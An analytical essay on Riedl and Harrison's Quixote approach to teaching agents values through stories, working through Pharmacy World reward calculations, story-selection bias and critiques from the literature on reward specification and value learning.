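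If the story reward served as the ethical reward, the ethical policy would be the route with the most story events. The method would treat the unnecessary ten-step stop from the earlier example as part of ethical behaviour and calculate a base value above 4 to make sure the agent included it, even though a designer wants to avoid that detour.

The designer therefore has to decide what counts as ethical before calculating how much to reward it. One option is to replace the rewards for events with a penalty of w if the agent arrives home without completing one of the stories. The table compares this penalty, with w = 13, to the original story reward with a base value of 10.

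| Route | Steps | Return with the story reward | Return with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 8 | 3 | −21 |
| Buying | 20 | 68 | −20 |
| Buying with an unnecessary stop | 30 | 80 | −30 |

Any w above 12 makes buying optimal, and no value of w makes the unnecessary stop worthwhile. If buying took 100 steps, w would have to be above 92, and the agent would still skip the stop. No base value of the original reward could both make buying optimal and keep the agent from making the stop. The penalty succeeds because it treats all complete stories alike. In Grześ's analysis, they all end with the same potential and only theft ends with a lower one, so the agent chooses between complete stories on the task reward alone. This is closer to Harrison and Riedl's stated aim of using stories to mark out a space of acceptable behaviour.

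Calculating w requires a model of the pharmacy and its surroundings, as well as a task reward, because w is measured in the same units. w also has to be large enough for the situation where stealing gains the agent the most. Suppose the queue takes 50 steps on one visit in a hundred. This adds only half a step to the average errand, but an agent that sees the queue can still decide to steal at the counter, so w has to be above about 50. If a real queue were longer than any in the model, stealing could become optimal again.

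The agent must also always have an honest way to finish, such as buying the weak drugs in Pharmacy World. Without one, an agent that failed both examinations could avoid the penalty only by never going home.

Finally, someone has to decide which departures from the stories deserve a penalty. An agent that already has enough money doesn't need to visit the bank, but if every story includes the bank, the agent would be penalized as heavily for skipping it as for stealing the medicine. A plot graph includes both going to the bank and paying, but it doesn't show which is morally required.

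## Whether a changed policy expresses the values in the stories

Riedl and Harrison hoped that nobody would have to list which acts are morally required, because stories would already contain that information. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, they hypothesized that an AI that could read and understand stories could learn the values a culture holds tacitly. If so, the agent that buys its medicine has learned something about honesty, but it may have learned only the usual steps at a pharmacy, which happen to include paying.

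### The argument that stories carry values

Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, calls the goal of giving computers a society's norms, customs, values and etiquette "machine enculturation". No one can write all of these out by hand for a setting as complex as the real world, but fiction contains examples of them. Some stories teach a value on purpose, such as the fable in which George Washington confesses to chopping down a cherry tree. Others are meant only to entertain, but their protagonists still act on the values of their culture, whether they are eating at a restaurant or saving the world. Riedl therefore treats what characters do as demonstrations of appropriate behaviour.

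A story can also describe a character's thoughts, which someone watching the same behaviour could not see. Stories are more practical too, Harrison said in WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, because they are plentiful, while teaching values through demonstrations or criticism would take a lot of human work.

In a 2016 Science Friday interview, *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong*, Riedl gave two answers to the problem that some characters shouldn't be copied. First, he argued that villains tend to get what they deserve, so a system should in theory be able to learn that some behaviour ends badly. Second, antiheroes are a small minority in everything a society has written, and machine learning picks out the most common patterns. The paper's version of this second argument, quoted in *First click can robots learn to behave by reading our books*, is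 that "subversive or contrarian texts will be washed out". Riedl opposed selecting only suitable stories because the selection might itself reinforce unintended behaviour.

The Gulf News opinion piece *We need robots to have morals. Could Shakespeare and Austen help?* offers *The Talented Mr Ripley*, *Lolita* and John Updike's Rabbit novels as counterexamples. A few novels cannot refute a claim about a whole literature, but they are more of a problem for Georgia Tech's announcement, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, which describes Quixote as earning rewards for acting like the protagonist.

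Quixote did not identify protagonists. Riedl told Science Friday that its first stories were closer to procedures, such as John walking to the bank, withdrawing money and standing in line. These stories have no villain. When the system learned from stories about a bank robbery, it rewarded both the robber's actions and his arrest.

Writers rarely state values explicitly and leave out what their readers already know, so Riedl thought that computers would probably need a human level of understanding to extract values from stories. Georgia Tech's announcement describes Quixote as best suited to robots with a limited purpose, and as a "primitive first step" towards general moral reasoning. Riedl wrote in a Huffington Post essay that an enculturated AI might still act immorally at times, as people do. He expected AIs that conformed to their society's values to neutralise or marginalise those that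 did not, but an experiment with a single agent cannot test this.

### What happens to a minority of bad stories

Quixote's published reward for each event is proportional to the share of stories that contain it, so even a few stories about theft would raise the reward for stealing, as long as Scheherazade kept stealing in its plot graph.

In the worked example from Pharmacy World, theft takes 8 steps and returns 3, and buying takes 20 steps and returns 68. Suppose now that a share q of the stories are about a thief who leaves the house, goes to the pharmacy, steals the medicine and goes home. The other stories contain the buyer's eight events. Three events occur in every story and earn the full base value of 10 each, the theft earns 10q, and the buyer's other five events earn 10(1 − q) each. After subtracting 1 for each remaining step, the returns are

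theft: 26 + 10q

buying: 68 − 50q.

Even one theft story among thousands raises the return from theft from 3 to about 26, because the trajectory tree then has a branch on which the thief earns full rewards for reaching the pharmacy and going home. Buying remains optimal until theft appears in more than 70 per cent of the stories. So when most stories show buying, it is still the optimal policy, as Riedl expected, but its lead over theft is smaller.

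That isn't reassuring, because people don't tell stories about events in proportion to how often they happen, as Riedl points out. A news story about a bank robbery includes what made that robbery different from others, and in a sense every story worth telling is an outlier. Suppose that one pharmacy visit in 1,000 ends in theft, and that people tell stories about half the thefts but only one ordinary visit in 10,000. A million visits then produce 500 stories about theft and about 100 about buying. Although 99.9 per cent of the customers paid, five in six stories contain a theft, so the agent's optimal policy is to steal.

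A human reader could infer from such stories that people normally pay, since otherwise the thefts would not be worth mentioning. Riedl cites this kind of inference, but Quixote only counts events. Riedl's practical solution is to crowdsource typical stories, which removes the bias towards the unusual. It also changes the evidence from stories that people in a culture choose to tell to what people write when asked how an errand goes.

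In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, one comment proposes teaching an AI as people teach children, with simple tales of good and evil first and morally complicated stories later. A reply compares this to training the layers of a neural network on increasingly advanced patterns. The order of the stories might matter for a neural network that learns in stages, but it would not change Quixote's optimal policy, because the system builds one plot graph from all its stories before the agent starts to learn. Leaving out bad stories would matter for Quixote, since a single theft story can add 23 to the return from theft, but Riedl wanted to avoid selecting stories this way.

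### Conventions, manners and reasons

Typical accounts of an errand mostly record conventions, such as where to queue. Riedl answered in the Science Friday interview that people who tell even a very simple story describe what should happen. Their characters stand in line, are polite and don't steal. Enculturation also includes customs and etiquette, so learning a convention is not a failure by his standard. This reply is fair as long as the agent can follow every step, but the stories don't show which steps matter most when it has to give up some of them.

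Suppose every pharmacy story includes greeting the pharmacist before paying, and each event again earns 11 more than an ordinary step. An agent that greets the pharmacist and then steals loses 22, the extra reward for paying and going home. The reward penalizes an agent more for paying without a greeting. That agent loses 33, because the tree does not advance past the missing greeting, so paying and going home earn nothing extra either.

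In a comment quoted in *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl explains that Quixote has not learned the lesson "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal after reading and emulating the stories". Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that learning from behaviour alone is not enough for ethics. They criticise inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward from what people do, but much of their argument also applies to learning from sequences of events.

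People judge an action partly by the intention behind it, the reasons for it, the norm it follows and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. These are hard to infer from behaviour. Two people may follow the same norm of helping someone in pain, one by calling a nurse and the other by holding the person's hand. An agent that has seen the right behaviour in every state might know what to do without knowing why.

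Arnold and colleagues describe a shop where an agent can buy or steal a trinket. The trinket costs 30 and is worth 60 to the agent, and a thief who gets caught receives a penalty of 100. Buying is then worth 30, ignoring a small deduction for each step. If a caught thief keeps the trinket, stealing is worth 60 − 100c, where c is the chance of getting caught. With c = 0.4, stealing is worth 20, so a shopper whose only reason not to steal is the penalty buys the trinket, just as an honest one does. Stories about the two would contain the same events. With c = 0.1, stealing is worth 50, and only the honest shopper still buys the trinket.

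An author could distinguish the two shoppers by writing that one paid out of fear. Quixote discards this information because the plot graph keeps only events and their order. In Anthropic's later experiments, explaining an assistant's values reduced misbehaviour much more than examples of good conduct alone, which suggests that the loss matters. Harrison (2024) has since moved in this direction. Slides from an ethics workshop list "black and white morality" as an issue for a system that extracts morals from comics, then turn to extracting principles.

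### Rules that depend on what happened before

A reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state cannot express some norms. Arnold and colleagues prove this with an example that amounts to a corridor between two rooms, where an agent that enters from one room must go on to the other. If the state is just "in the corridor", it doesn't include which room the agent came from. Whatever the reward, at least one optimal policy makes the same choice in the corridor every time, and any such policy breaks the norm.

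The failure rate is higher than the 50% that Arnold and colleagues give. An agent that always turns right keeps coming back from the right room, so it breaks the rule on every visit after the first. Only an agent that chooses at random follows the rule half the time.

As a remedy, they consider adding the relevant history to the state, as Quixote's trajectory tree does, but they object that something outside the learning algorithm has to determine which history is relevant. In Quixote the plot graph determines this, so the tree records only events from the stories. If the agent knocks over a display on its way in and ought to apologise at the counter, the tree has no node for that. Recording everything would not help, because the agent would never be in the same state twice and could not apply what it had learned.

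In *Towards learning from stories*, the stories are supposed to define a "space of acceptable behaviors", but David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward of this kind makes exactly those policies optimal. Suppose an agent in a pharmacy passes two tills and may pay at either, but must pay exactly once, and the state does not record whether it has paid. Let y be the amount that paying at the second till adds to the return. Paying only at the first till beats paying at both only if y is negative, and paying only at the second till beats not paying only if y is positive, so no reward can satisfy both conditions.

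With the trajectory tree, paying moves the agent to a new node, so the reward at the second till can depend on what happened at the first, which removes the difficulty. A large enough penalty for arriving home without a complete story then keeps the agent within the space of stories. So Quixote's published reward favours longer stories over shorter ones because of how that reward was chosen, not because of a limit on what rewards can express.

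### What reward invariance can settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) provides a general way to compare rewards. It groups rewards by something they determine, such as the set of optimal policies, so that all rewards in a group give the same result. The 1999 theorem identifies changes that always keep a reward in its group. Skalse and colleagues extend the theorem to all changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

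When the agent chooses between theft and buying, a story reward with a base value below 5/7 is in the same group as the task reward, and one with a higher base value is in the group for which buying is optimal. The groups depend on the environment. For example, a longer route for the buyer raises the threshold. So the theory can show that a story reward changed the objective, and in which environments.

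The grouping does not show which group is right. Skalse and colleagues assume that there is a true reward and ask how much can be learned about it from the data. The pharmacy robot in *How to train a robot to be nice* (2016) earns a large reward for the medicine and loses a small amount for each action. If that is the true reward, the stories introduced an error. But if the true reward is whatever people would want after thinking about theft, the original reward was already wrong and the stories may have corrected it. The optimal policy is calculated the same way in both cases.

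The framework can, however, show when stories are too ambiguous for a purpose. Data are sufficient for a purpose if every reward that fits them gives the same result for it. Stories from the shop where c = 0.4 fit both an honest shopper's reward and a frightened shopper's. Both rewards make buying optimal there, so the ambiguity is harmless if the agent only shops there, but it matters if the agent moves to the shop where c = 0.1.

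### Ranking whole episodes

Judging whether the change is right requires comparing the agent's rewards with what people think of its behaviour. The table lists seven ways of doing the medicine errand. The route lengths are invented, the base value is 10, and every event has full weight.

| Episode | Steps | Story events | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys after the clinic turns it away once | 26 | 10 | 84 |
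| Buys, with an unnecessary stop | 30 | 10 | 80 |
| Buys | 20 | 8 | 68 |
| Buys, and also steals money from the bank | 21 | 8 | 67 |
| Follows the story to the counter, then steals | 20 | 6 | 46 |
| Steals | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Buys with cash and a prescription it already had | 9 | 1 | 2 |

Most people would presumably rank the four honest episodes above the three that involve stealing. The reward ranks the honest episode higher in 9 of the 12 pairs of one honest and one dishonest episode. All three mistakes involve the agent that already had cash and a prescription. The stories always include a trip to the bank, so the tree stops at that point and this agent gets no more reward for paying than a thief gets for stealing. It scores slightly lower than the thief because asking for the medicine takes an extra step.

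The reward is also nearly the same whether or not the buyer robs the bank on the way. The robbery adds one step, and the agent avoids it only because it gains nothing from the money.

If the reward ranked every pair as people do, it would express their judgement of these episodes, whatever their reasons. The actual result suggests that the reward measures resemblance to the stories, and that honesty scores well when it takes its usual form. The agent's policy in Pharmacy World could not show this, because the agent never starts out with money there.

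Readers could provide real judgements by comparing pairs of transcripts, as they did in the *Story Shaping* experiments. When outcomes depend on chance, readers would also have to say how much worse one episode is than another. The agent maximises an average, so a small chance of a disaster can outweigh a large chance of a minor delay only if the numbers assigned to them reflect how much worse the disaster is.

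### How long a delay makes theft optimal

A buyer that completes eight events in N steps has a return of 88 − N, compared with 3 for theft, so theft becomes optimal again when buying takes more than 85 steps, or 65 more than usual. The figure is only 22 for an agent already at the counter, because it keeps its earlier rewards whatever it does next.

Theft stories lower these figures. If one story in ten is about the thief, theft returns 27 and buying returns 63, and the delay that makes theft optimal from the start falls from 65 steps to 36. A reward that ranks episodes more accurately can still be worse at preventing theft. With the penalty of 13 for arriving home without completing a story, more than one extra step makes theft optimal again.

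People could say how long they think a robot should queue before stealing becomes acceptable. If a step is a minute and they answer an hour, the agent's threshold of 22 steps is too low and the designer should raise the base value. If the threshold were above their answer, the agent would wait longer than they want. A match would be weak evidence that the agent shares their value, since the stories could have produced the right threshold by accident. It would help to measure the thresholds for skipping other actions too. In the greeting example, the agent steals to save more than 22 steps but omits the greeting only to save more than 33, even though stealing is worse than omitting a greeting.

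Many people would answer that no queue justifies theft. If rewards are not discounted and each step has a reward of −1, no finite reward can guarantee that the agent never steals, because a queue can always be longer. Discounting limits the total penalty for waiting. At γ = 0.99, even waiting forever adds up to only −100, and a penalty above 99 for arriving home with stolen medicine outweighs any delay, so the agent would wait forever in an endless queue rather than steal.

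Arnold and colleagues prefer to state such norms explicitly and let the agent maximise its reward only among the actions that satisfy them as fully as possible. In their example, an agent on a 3 × 3 grid can finish in either of two corners, and a norm forbids the one that is easier to reach. The agent learns to go to the other corner, however many extra steps that takes and even if the forbidden corner has the higher reward. But someone has to write the norm, and learning from stories was meant to avoid that work.

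### A closed bank and an emergency

Suppose the agent visits the clinic, gets a prescription and walks to the bank, which is closed. It has completed four events, if arriving at a closed bank still counts as one. The agent can't buy anything without money, an episode ends only when it brings drugs home, and each further step lowers its return by 1, so its best course is to go to the pharmacy and steal. If the whole trip takes 18 steps, it returns 44 − 18 = 26, while stealing straight away returns 3. The optimal policy is therefore to see the doctor, walk to the bank as an honest customer would, and then steal the drugs.

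A designer could let the episode end when the agent comes home without the medicine. If skipping the pharmacy saves 4 steps, going home gives a return of 30, and the agent gives up instead of stealing. Most people would approve of that choice, but the agent makes it only because the walk is shorter. Once the story can't continue, the published reward neither rewards getting the medicine nor penalizes theft. An agent that preferred honesty would also go home when the bank is closed, so the designer would also have to try a layout in which stealing is the shorter way to finish.

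In an emergency, people may want the agent to steal. Suppose the patient needs the medicine within 12 steps. The reward doesn't include the patient's condition, so buying still returns 68 and theft 3, and the agent buys the medicine and arrives 8 steps too late. If the designer adds a penalty for arriving late, theft becomes optimal only when the penalty is above 65, or above 135 if the base value is 20 instead of 10. At the published base value of 10, the agent steals to avoid a 70-step detour but not to prevent a harm that the designer penalizes by 60.

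*Towards learning from stories* allows the agent to leave the plot graph in extreme situations and whenever doing so would let it reach its goal more efficiently. Efficiency is also what made theft attractive. If an agent left the story to help the patient but never to avoid a queue, that would show that the reward distinguishes extreme situations from efficiency. But a story reward combined with a penalty for each step cannot make this distinction unless someone also assigns a value to the patient's health.

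People also disagree about emergencies, such as whether theft can be right when a life is at stake. They would judge the same policy differently, so a result holds only for the people who supplied the judgements. Riedl accepted a version of this when he told Science Friday that designers would have to collect stories from each society where they wanted to use an agent. Those stories would also need to cover unusual days. Riedl observes that people often tell a story because something unexpected got in the way of a familiar activity. Closed banks and emergencies are therefore common in fiction, but people asked to describe a typical errand leave most of them out.
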